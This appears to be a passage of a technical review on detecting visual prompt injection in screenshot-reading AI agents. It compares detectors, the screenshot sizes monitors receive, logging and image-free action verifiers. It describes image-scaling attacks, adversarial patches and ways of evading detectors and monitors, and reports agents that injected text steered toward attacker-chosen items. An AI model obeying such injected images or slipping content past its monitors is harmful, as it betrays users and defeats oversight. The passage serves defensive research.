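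The 2023 study by Quiring and colleagues made the spectrum test more precise. An image-scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, and the defender knows the spacing. If a 2,560-pixel-wide image will be shrunk to 512 pixels, the altered pixels repeat every five pixels, or 512 times across the image, so the spectrum should have peaks at 512 and 1,024 waves per image width. One new detector measures the spectrum's strength at the expected positions, and another measures how far the strongest nearby point lies from each expected position. A photograph of a radiator grille also has peaks in its spectrum, but usually at other positions.

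They also compared each image with a copy repaired by their median filter. For attacks on a small area, they compared the two patch by patch.

For each combination of library and kernel, the study used 585 attack images and 585 untouched photographs. It used half of each set to choose a detector threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, and the other half to test the detector. The table gives average accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the middle column, the attack blended in the hidden picture at 30% strength. In the last column, it added only a black square covering 0.4% of the small image.

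| Detector | Whole image replaced | Faint blend | Small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from expected peaks | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a repaired copy | 99.8% | 93.5% | about 50% |
| Shrink and enlarge, comparing brightness counts | 98.9% | 92.5% | about 50% |
| Shrink and enlarge, comparing pixels | 98.5% | 60% or less | about 50% |
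| Comparison with a repaired copy, by patch | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Darkest-pixel filter | about 85% | 60% or less | about 50% |
| Count of spectrum points | 50% | 60% or less | 50% |

The last row conflicts with the 98.9% accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured for their spectrum count. In the 2023 tests, the count flagged no images. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to harmless photographs that naturally have several peaks, but those should cause false alarms, not missed attacks. The two teams may have implemented the count differently.

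Most detectors fail on the small square because nearly all of the image is still genuine. Quiring and colleagues overstate how many of these attacks their patch comparisons catch. Their figure of at least three out of four is the accuracy, which also counts harmless images correctly passed. With about 1% false alarms, 76.4% accuracy means that the detector caught only about 54% of the attacks. The best peak detector caught about 81%. A hidden line of text would normally cover more of the image than this square but less than a whole picture, so its detection rate probably falls between the rates for those two.

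All of these tests used photographs. Screenshots are full of evenly spaced lines, table grids and rows of text, so the false-alarm rates may not carry over to them.

### Attackers who know the detector

The peak detectors did best against ordinary attacks but worst against attacks designed to evade them. Quiring and colleagues weakened the peaks in some attack images and added decoy peaks to others. Against the small square, either method could reduce detection accuracy to about 33%. Attacks evidently made up two thirds of the test images, so at 33% the detector missed almost all of them. With weakened peaks, the square still succeeded about 77% of the time.

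Hiding a whole picture was harder. Weakening the peaks enough to cut detection accuracy to 63.1% also made the image visibly duller and lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 83.7%. Adding decoy peaks worked better for the attacker. Detection accuracy fell to 50.3% and the attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time, although the image lost some contrast.

Quiring and colleagues consider the shrink-and-enlarge and repair comparisons robust, but they did not attack them in this study. They argue that enlarging uses every pixel of the small image, so a picture that appears after shrinking must remain after enlarging. This argument holds for comparing pixels directly but not for comparing brightness counts. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, the brightness comparison caught 94.5% of faint whole-image attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. Detection fell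 sharply when the attacker gave the hidden picture the same mix of light and dark pixels as the visible one.

The 2023 study recommends combining both kinds of detector. A majority vote among four detectors made no errors in the whole-image tests. For the small square, a pair of detectors caught 86% of attacks with 2% false alarms. The study left out the attack by Gao and colleagues, which hides a slight adversarial perturbation instead of a new picture, so comparing the image with a shrunk and re-enlarged copy would reveal little.

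### ScaleGuard compares the text

Comparing pixels works poorly on the coarse-letter images of Zhao and colleagues, which carry their message in broad areas of light and shade. These images have no regularly spaced altered pixels, and shrinking removes the texture from any busy picture, harmless or not. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare what a model can read at each size. Zeeshan and Satti had suggested checks across several sizes in 2025 but did not test them.

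The detector, ScaleGuard, first has a model read the image at 512 × 512 pixels. It then makes nine smaller copies, called probes, by shrinking the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with each of three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos). The model reads these too. If enough probes contain similar text that is missing from the 512 × 512 version, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

Two thresholds control the decision, one for how many probes must agree and one for how similar their text must be. Zhao and colleagues set both using 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and then tested ScaleGuard on 70 new images of each kind. The target model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

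Without a defence, 43 of the 70 attacks (61.4%) succeeded. ScaleGuard rejected 28 attack images, two of which would have failed anyway, so 17 attacks (24.3%) still succeeded. It rejected none of the clean images. The test images had different scenes from those used to set the thresholds but apparently contained the same ten hidden phrases, so it is unclear how well ScaleGuard would detect attacks with new wording.

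Five generic filters had almost no effect on the full set of 100 attack images:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
| Median filter | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area resampling | 69% |
| Light blur | 67% |
| Random masking, majority of five copies | 68% |

The letters are too broad for a light blur or a small median filter to erase.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ScaleGuard against an attack adapted to it. They trained the image generator for 100 steps on eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard, then made 40 new attack images. Of these, 42.5% succeeded without a defence and 15.0% succeeded with ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard again rejected none of the matching clean images.

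The adapted attacker did worse than the original, but this is weak evidence that ScaleGuard resists adaptation. The original training ran for 1,500 steps per round, so 100 steps on eight pictures was a light attempt. ScaleGuard also stopped about the same share of working attacks before adaptation (26 of 43) as after it (11 of 17), which suggests that the generator had not learned to evade it. Part of the drop from 61.4% to 42.5% may come from the choice of scenes, since the adapted test used only four of the original seven.

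The results also depend on how strictly a judge defines reading the hidden phrase. When Zhao and colleagues required an exact match, ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test. In the adapted test, the rate fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, but that is a drop from seven images to three and could be due to chance.

### What zero false alarms in 70 can establish

A detector with a true false-alarm rate *p* passes 70 independent clean images without an alarm with probability (1 − *p*)⁷⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

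(1 − *p*)⁷⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.2%

So the true rate is at most about 4%, with 95% confidence. The 40 clean images from the second test give a looser limit of 7.2%. They shared scenes with the first 70, so combining the two sets would overstate the evidence.

For an agent that takes 300 screenshots in a day, even much lower rates would be a nuisance:

| True false-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 300 screenshots | Chance of at least one |
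|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 12.6 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of a day without a false alarm, the agent would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.017%, or one in 5,850. Confirming that rate would take a test on roughly 17,500 clean images with no false alarms. The calculation treats screenshots as independent, but an agent often sees nearly the same screen many times, so false alarms would come in clusters. More days would be free of them, but they would sometimes block a task at every step.

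Most alarms could also be false. Suppose one screenshot in 1,000 contains an attack, ScaleGuard catches 40% of attacks, as it did in the first test, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. In 100,000 screenshots, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

The clean images in the study were also matched to the attack scenes and were not screenshots. A screenshot has many words that blur in the probes, and a model that misreads them the same way several times could produce "new" text. Other injection detectors raise many false alarms on real page layouts. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector trained to find injections wrongly flagged 6.08% of harmless full-page screenshots, and Claude Haiku 4.5, given only instructions, flagged 33.83%. Those detectors look for any injected instruction, so their rates don't predict ScaleGuard's, but both rates are far above one false alarm in thousands.

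### The cost of ten views

ScaleGuard reads every image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes. The number of pixels is less of a problem than it sounds. Three probes each at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original width and height contain

3 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) ≈ 0.98

times as many pixels as the full view. If the software sends the probes at their reduced size, all ten views together cost about as much as two full ones. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price used earlier, that is about $38 per thousand 2560 × 1440 screenshots, on top of the agent's own $19. If it enlarges every probe to full size first, the check costs about $190. Neither figure includes the ten transcripts that the model has to write, which could be long for a page full of text.

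A developer who knows exactly how the agent's images are resized could compare just the original and the model view. This would also cover kernels that ScaleGuard leaves out, such as nearest neighbour and plain bilinear, and it would ignore text that appears only at sizes the agent never receives.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) also saves time by running a quick check first. It makes ten altered copies of an image by cropping, masking, blurring and JPEG compression, and a vision encoder processes them in one batch. If the encoder's outputs are similar enough, the system accepts the image. About 95% of clean images pass this check, and the check and answer together take 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without any defence. If an image fails, the model describes every copy, and if the descriptions disagree, a second model combines them into one answer. The full process takes 22.9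 seconds.

VALD still flagged 4% to 7% of clean images, but these false alarms are much easier to tolerate because a flagged image gets a slower answer instead of a rejection. However, the tests covered image descriptions, and an agent would need a way to combine ten proposed clicks.

### Attacks that look the same at every size

ScaleGuard looks only for text that appears when an image shrinks, so most of the attacks described in earlier sections should pass:

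| Image | Text in the full view | Text in the probes | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse letters under texture | none | appears | reject |
| Large, plainly visible instruction | present | present | accept |
| Small or faint instruction | present | disappears | accept |
| Adversarial patch | none | none | accept |
| Hidden pixels for a kernel not among the probes | none | none | accept |
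| Harmless illusion with hidden words | none | appears | reject |

Rejecting text that disappears would catch some small instructions, but also nearly every page with small print.

Comparing descriptions or encoder outputs could catch some adversarial patches, but an attacker who uses expectation over transformation can remove the disagreement this check depends on. Kadvil and colleagues saw this with M-Attack, an existing attack that uses crops during optimisation. They scored LLaVA-1.5's descriptions by their similarity to correct ones. Clean images scored 0.722 and attacked images 0.360. Comparing only crops left the attacked images' score at 0.359, while comparing blurred copies, which M-Attack does not use during optimisation, raised it to 0.707.

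## What monitors can catch in downsampled screenshots

ScaleGuard makes its own smaller copies of the full-size image, which a monitor that receives only a shrunken copy can't do. If a clean screenshot and an attacked one shrink to the same image, such a monitor has to give both the same score, however large or well trained it is.

### How much a small copy can reveal

A similar limit applies when the shrunken images are merely alike. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability that a clean screenshot shrinks to the small image *z*, and *Q*(*z*) the probability that an attacked one does. A monitor raises an alarm for some set *A* of small images, so its catch rate is *Q*(*A*) and its false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*). The difference between them obeys

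*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ *D*, where *D* = ½ × the sum of |*Q*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)| over all small images

*D*, the total variation distance, is 0 when clean and attacked screenshots produce each downsampled image equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same one. The best possible monitor flags exactly the images that attacked screenshots produce more often than clean ones do, and its catch rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by *D*.

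If a 1920 × 1080 page contains a line of 12-pixel text and the monitor receives a 640 × 360 thumbnail, the text is 4 pixels high in the thumbnail. At that size, a copyright notice and an instruction to the agent both appear as a thin grey band of about the same length and darkness, while an agent that works from the full-size page can read every word.

The two thumbnails probably aren't identical. A letter 6 pixels wide covers 2 × 4 thumbnail pixels, and the grey values of those eight pixels could in principle distinguish one letter from another. But the models that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested needed a font size of about 8 to 10 pixels, so a real monitor will usually fall well short of the theoretical limit. The monitor's input is identical in both cases mainly when the attacker's pixels never reach it, because a narrow kernel skipped them, a crop removed them, or the monitor skipped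 that screenshot.

Suppose 60% of attacks use text this small and have thumbnails that are statistically the same as those of clean pages, while the other 40% are obvious. *D* is then at most 0.4, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 41% of the attacks.

Shrinking a screenshot never increases *D*, because anyone who has the full-size image can make the small copy. In principle, a monitor with the full-size image can therefore do at least as well as one with only the small copy, though in practice it can do worse if it doesn't make that copy.

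### Larger, identical and smaller views

The monitor view can have more pixels than the model view, the same pixels, or fewer. The table compares these cases for three attacks, assuming each attack works on the agent.

| Attack | Monitor gets a larger image | Monitor gets the same image | Monitor gets a smaller image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text revealed by shrinking | Likely to miss it | Can read what the agent reads | Helps with coarse letters, but usually loses text hidden in scattered pixels |
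| Small visible text | Helps, and may reveal text the agent can't read | Can read what the agent reads | Blind |
| Pixel-level patch | Probably not fooled, but has no text to find | Both models may be fooled | Probably not fooled, because the pattern blurs, but the page looks normal |

A smaller view helps a monitor read only the coarse letters that Zhao and colleagues hid under texture, and only at sizes where the monitor can't read ordinary text. The next table applies their measurements to a 512-pixel picture on a 2560 × 1440 screen. The last column shows how often models recovered a phrase they had missed at 512 pixels. The tests used the picture alone, so the rates could be lower when the picture is part of a busy screenshot.

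| Width of monitor's copy | 16-pixel text becomes | 512-pixel picture becomes | Hidden phrase recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,680 pixels | 10.5 pixels | 336 pixels | 5.60% |
| 1,120 pixels | 7 pixels | 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 640 pixels | 4 pixels | 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 320 pixels | 2 pixels | 64 pixels | 58.75% |

No single width in the table works for both kinds of text. A monitor that reads a thumbnail would also flag phrases that an agent working at full size probably can't read. To catch text hidden in scattered pixels, the monitor needs the agent's exact output size and kernel.

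A monitor that sees a larger view of the screenshot than the agent does may raise alarms about visible text that is too small for the agent to read. Those alarms are still useful if the agent can zoom in later.

Showing the monitor the same image as the agent solves the reading problem but may give the monitor the agent's weaknesses. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch that caused three Llama models to write the same malicious program. If the agent ran on one of those models and the monitor on another, the patch might affect both. The test doesn't show that the patch would make a monitor answer "safe", because all three models had an agent's instructions and the same target output. An attacker who had both models' weights could optimise a patch to produce a different output from each, though that would be harder. A patch made only for the agent might instead cause the monitor to write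 the malicious program in place of its verdict. The software should treat any verdict it can't parse as an alarm.

Running the monitor on a different model family from the agent's makes it less likely that one patch will fool both, since the same patch did not work on a fourth Llama model. But even a monitor that the patch doesn't fool won't find an instruction in the image, because there isn't one.

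### What screenshot guardrails have achieved

A guardrail is a separate check that decides whether an input or action is safe. Three studies from 2026 tested guardrails on screenshots. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) presented a fast detector that uses no large model. *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, September 2026) tested six general models on finding injected text and marking its location. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, October 2026) tested a detector on phone screens where an agent had to choose a product, hotel or restaurant.

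| Detector | Images | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught and located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and separate pictures | 66% | 9% | No location given |
| GPT-5.6-luna (Lee and Choi) | Web pages, tall ones in overlapping crops | 73.4% | 11.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Lee and Choi) | Same | 54.1% | 17.9% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Lee and Choi) | Same | 48.2% | 12.6% | 45.3% |
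| Gemma 4 31B (Lee and Choi) | Same | 42.1% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Lee and Choi) | Same | 40.3% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Lee and Choi) | Same | 63.4% | 47.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (DIBench) | Phone screenshots | 18.2–99.7% | 0% | No location given |

None of the three studies gives the pixel size of the images its detectors received, so the results don't show how small a screenshot can be before a detector fails. The studies also used different attacks. Qwen3-VL-32B appears twice, with very different results.

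SnapGuard combines two tests. One measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot and treats an unusually uniform image as suspicious. The other extracts text by OCR and searches it for phrases that request an action, such as clicking a link or entering a password. The second test also runs OCR on a copy of the screenshot in which every nearly white pixel is inverted. For example, inversion turns a white page with a brightness of 255 black but leaves faint letters at 238 unchanged, which makes them easy to read.

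This second test would work less well if the monitor received a smaller copy. Shrinking the page to a third of its width and height mixes a one-pixel stroke with a gray level of 238 into the white around it, which gives about 249. SnapGuard counts anything above 240 as nearly white, so it would invert the letters along with the page, leaving them only 6 levels apart. Shrinking also changes how sharp the edges are, so the threshold for the first test would probably need resetting.

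Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with GPT-4o, which they instructed to look for injections:

| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks using text or interface elements | 70–82% | 80–93% |
| WebInject's pixel changes | 53% | 0% |
| Altered pictures from a web-agent benchmark, on their own | 75% | 4% |
| Attacks from the same benchmark, in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
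| Harmless pictures | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard's overall false-alarm rate of 9% is the average of the last two rows. On screenshots alone it is 14%, or about 42 false alarms for an agent that takes 300 screenshots in a day. SnapGuard flagged the benchmark's attacked screenshots no more often than harmless ones, so it has not been shown to detect that attack. Its success against WebInject is also hard to explain, because WebInject adds fine variation to a page and SnapGuard flags pages with too little variation. The WebInject test pages may have been plainer than the harmless ones.

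SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. Almost all of that time went on OCR.

Lee and Choi built their test from 9,954 pairs of a user request and a screenshot. They counted an attack as located if the detector's box and the true box shared at least 30% of the area they covered together. Knowing the location lets a person check an alarm quickly, and could let the software mask the suspicious region instead of stopping the task. Llama 4 Scout caught 40.3% of attacks but usually pointed to the wrong part of the page.

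To improve the boxes, Lee and Choi had the model transcribe the text inside its box. If the transcription didn't match the text the model had quoted as evidence, the software searched for that quotation elsewhere on the page. Under a stricter overlap rule, this raised Gemma 4's share of correct boxes from 25.3% to 49.0% without changing its verdicts.

They also replaced injected lines with lines that fitted the user's request, in the same position and style. After the change, GPT-5.6-luna stopped flagging 79.8% of the attacks it had caught, while Gemma 3 stopped flagging only 22.9%. Gemma 3 was apparently reacting more to how the text looked than to what it meant. Such a detector might still flag attacks in a thumbnail with illegible words, but it would also flag harmless banners.

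In DIBench, the detector answered only yes or no. Hu and colleagues tested it first with the screenshot alone, then with both the screenshot and the agent's written plan. The last column shows how often the agent chose the attacker's item when it had not done so on the matching clean screen. The ranges cover four agent programs and two models.

| Wording of the injected text | Caught from the image | Caught from image and plan | Attack success |
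|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 18.2% | 0–9.3% | 7.9–30.1% |
| Instruction with formatting symbols | 21.2% | 0–5.3% | 6.4–21.5% |
| False claim that a task is complete | 79.3% | 8.0–20.0% | 8.8–31.8% |
| Order to ignore earlier context | 97.0% | 53.3–69.3% | 32.7–44.6% |
| Several of these combined | 99.7% | 60.0–77.3% | 30.6–52.2% |

The detector caught blatant wording but missed most of the plain instructions, which still changed a fair number of choices. Some agents read and followed those instructions, so the detector probably missed them more because it misjudged the text than because the resolution was too low. A sharper image would not necessarily improve detection.

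Adding the plan made detection worse for every wording. The tests with the plan produced no false alarms, but the percentages suggest that each used 75 screens, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

### The missing resolution experiment

No published study appears to have varied the size of a monitor's screenshots while keeping the monitor and the attacks the same. DIBench instead resized the agent's input to 90% and 75% of its original size. The attack success rate against one agent was 45.8% at the original size, 50.7% at 90% and 46.7% at 75%. Against another agent, it fell from 52.2% to 44.0% and then 40.0%. If each resized test used 75 screens, as the percentages suggest, differences of about five points could easily be due to chance.

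Du and colleagues mention rescaling and low-resolution displays as reasons to test SnapGuard's robustness, but their test added random noise. Noise disturbs fine detail without reducing the number of pixels, so it is a poor substitute for downsampling. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects attacks from a model's internal activity, does specify its image size. It tested 14-point text on 800 × 400 images that had not been rescaled, so it measured performance on easily readable text. If such a detector reads the internal activity of the agent's own model, it is certain to work from the same image that model receives.

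Lee and Choi's data would suit the missing experiment. Their text lines were about 50 pixels high, so they would stay legible even at a third of that size. A researcher could shrink the 6,168 matched pairs of harmful and harmless lines step by step and record the size at which a monitor starts giving both lines in a pair the same verdict. A second set with 12-pixel text would cover small print.

### When the monitor skips screenshots

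To save money, a monitor may check only some of the screenshots. For a skipped one, *D* is zero.

Video models face a similar problem because they usually receive only a few evenly spaced frames. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic footage and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. Averaged over the three kinds of footage, the models' miss rates ranged from 93% to 100%. One model, which chose key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, missed 98%.

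Skipped frames probably explain only part of this. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, so a four-second clip at a random position has about a 53% chance of containing one. In two further tests, the harmful footage appeared in every frame:

| Placement of the harmful footage | Share of videos missed |
|---|---|
| Four seconds, full screen | 93–100% |
| Every frame, in a corner, at a fifth of the width and height | 71–99% |
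| Every frame, full screen, half transparent | 76–100% |

Cao and colleagues found that one model's vision encoder recognised harmful videos much better on its own than the complete model did, so the model had received the information but failed to report it. However, these figures come without matching false-alarm rates, and a model that answers no to every question would also miss 100%. The figures show that the models are poor monitors, but not how much of the failure comes from frames or detail the models never received.

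If a monitor checks every fifth screenshot and an injected message appears in only one, the monitor has a 20% chance of checking that screenshot. With GPT-5.6-luna's catch rate of 73.4%, the overall chance of an alarm is about 15%. The monitor will check a message that stays on the screen for five screenshots, but the agent may already have obeyed it by then.

Agents often keep old screenshots in their input, so a monitor that skips some steps can still see the screenshots from those steps later. The agent in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) received 1280 × 720 copies of a 1920 × 1080 screen, including the last three as its history. A monitor that read this whole input at every third step would get every screenshot, up to two steps late. Before a risky action goes ahead, it would be safer to check the screenshot the agent based its decision on.

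The screen can also change after the monitor has approved a screenshot. One method in the same study can abort a click, after which the agent decides again based on the new screen. Developers who use such a method should also send the new screenshot to the monitor.

### What developers disclose about their monitors

Developers can't easily judge from public documentation whether a provider's monitor receives large enough images. Anthropic and Google both have such monitors, but Anthropic's guide doesn't give the size of the images its monitor receives, so a developer can't tell which column of the comparison table applies.

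To judge what a monitor can catch, a developer needs to know the pixel dimensions of the monitor's input, whether it includes every screenshot and zoomed-in crop, whether the monitor resizes images with the same kernel as the agent's pipeline, and whether it is given the user's request. Providers may have good reason to keep some of these details from attackers. In that case, providers could publish catch rates for standard test injections at several font sizes, along with the false-alarm rate on ordinary screens.

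### Storing the exact model input

If a monitor misses an attack, investigators need to know what the agent received. A log that keeps only thumbnails loses the same detail that a monitor loses by reading only thumbnails. Saving the logged screenshots as JPEGs can also remove the pixel pattern that caused the attack.

The most useful log stores both the original screenshot and the image the developer's software sent to the model, in a lossless format. Investigators can then look for text that appears in only one of them and run better detectors on old incidents. The log should also record the model version, the *detail* setting or its equivalent, every crop, and the order of the images. If the provider shrinks images again on its servers, only the provider can store the final version.

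Storage is manageable. An uncompressed 2560 × 1440 screenshot takes about 11 megabytes, so 300 a day take 3.3 gigabytes, and PNG usually needs much less for a screen with large plain areas. A team could save more space by storing only the original, the exact version of the resizing code and a *hash* of the model input. A hash is a short value computed from the image that changes if any pixel changes. If rerunning the code later gives a different hash, the team knows it has not reproduced the agent's input.

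A log can be reviewed later, whereas a preview helps only if somebody looks at the right moment, but a log prevents nothing by itself. It also collects private messages, account details and anything else on the screen, so it needs strict access rules and a deletion date.

Logs matter partly because an agent can finish a task even when an attack has changed its choice. In DIBench, one agent made a choice in 42.0% of clean trials and 72.4% of trials with the combined wording, and the share of choices that fitted the user's request rose from 28.4% to 46.9%. Yet in 45.8% of the attacked trials, the injection had moved the agent to the attacker's item. A team that looked only at completed tasks would have missed this and concluded that the agent had improved.

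### Checking actions without the image

Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next actions. A malicious image can't act on the verifier directly, because the verifier never receives it. Resizing, cropping and skipped frames don't affect the check, which works the same way for hidden text, small print and pixel patches.

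A verifier should work best when the attack leads to an action unrelated to the task. For example, even without the screenshot, it could reject a program that fills up the computer's memory if the user had asked for a summary of recent social media posts.

Such a verifier is also limited by the information it receives. If the agent would propose the same action with and without the attack, the verifier must give both the same score. If a user asks for the cheapest headphones and the agent selects a particular pair, the verifier can't tell whether they are the cheapest without information about the other pairs. It has even less information when the proposed action is just a click at x = 711, y = 402. The verifier is therefore a weak defence against the manipulated choices in DIBench and against WebMirage and PRAC, the product-image attacks described earlier.

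The developer can give the verifier some of the missing facts without a picture, such as the website's address, the type of button, the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. For shopping, the software could compare prices taken from the page's underlying data. Hu and colleagues recommend similar comparisons before an agent commits to a choice. These facts should come from structured fields where possible, because a product title or button label may contain an injected instruction aimed at the verifier.

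The agent's own output can also carry an attack. Aichberger and colleagues' patches controlled every word the model wrote, so a patch could in principle add a comment to convince the verifier that the user had approved the action. The verifier should therefore receive only the action the software will execute, without comments or explanations. DIBench gives a further reason for caution, because its detector caught fewer attacks when it also received the agent's plan, although it still had the image.

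None of the studies described here tested a complete image-free verifier. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Lee and Choi. They took commands that a detector had quoted from the screen, wrote new user requests that asked for exactly those commands, and had each model judge the pairs without the image. GPT-5.6-luna correctly accepted 99.9% of the pairs, but Qwen3-VL-32B accepted only 58.7%. Asking more directly whether the command departed from the request raised Qwen's figure to 73.1% and Llama 4 Scout's from 29.9% to 91.2%, but lowered Gemma 3's from 52.9% to 27.0%.

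These were easy cases because each request matched its command. Real tasks include many steps that the user never mentioned, such as closing a cookie notice or opening a menu. When Lee and Choi asked the more direct question about harmless commands that differed from the request, false alarms rose for five of the six models.

A developer can reduce false alarms by checking only actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions, outgoing messages and new programs. If 10 of an agent's 300 daily actions qualify, a verifier with a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts it about once every ten days instead of three times a day. But the list has to be complete, since an ordinary click on *Confirm* can also send a payment.
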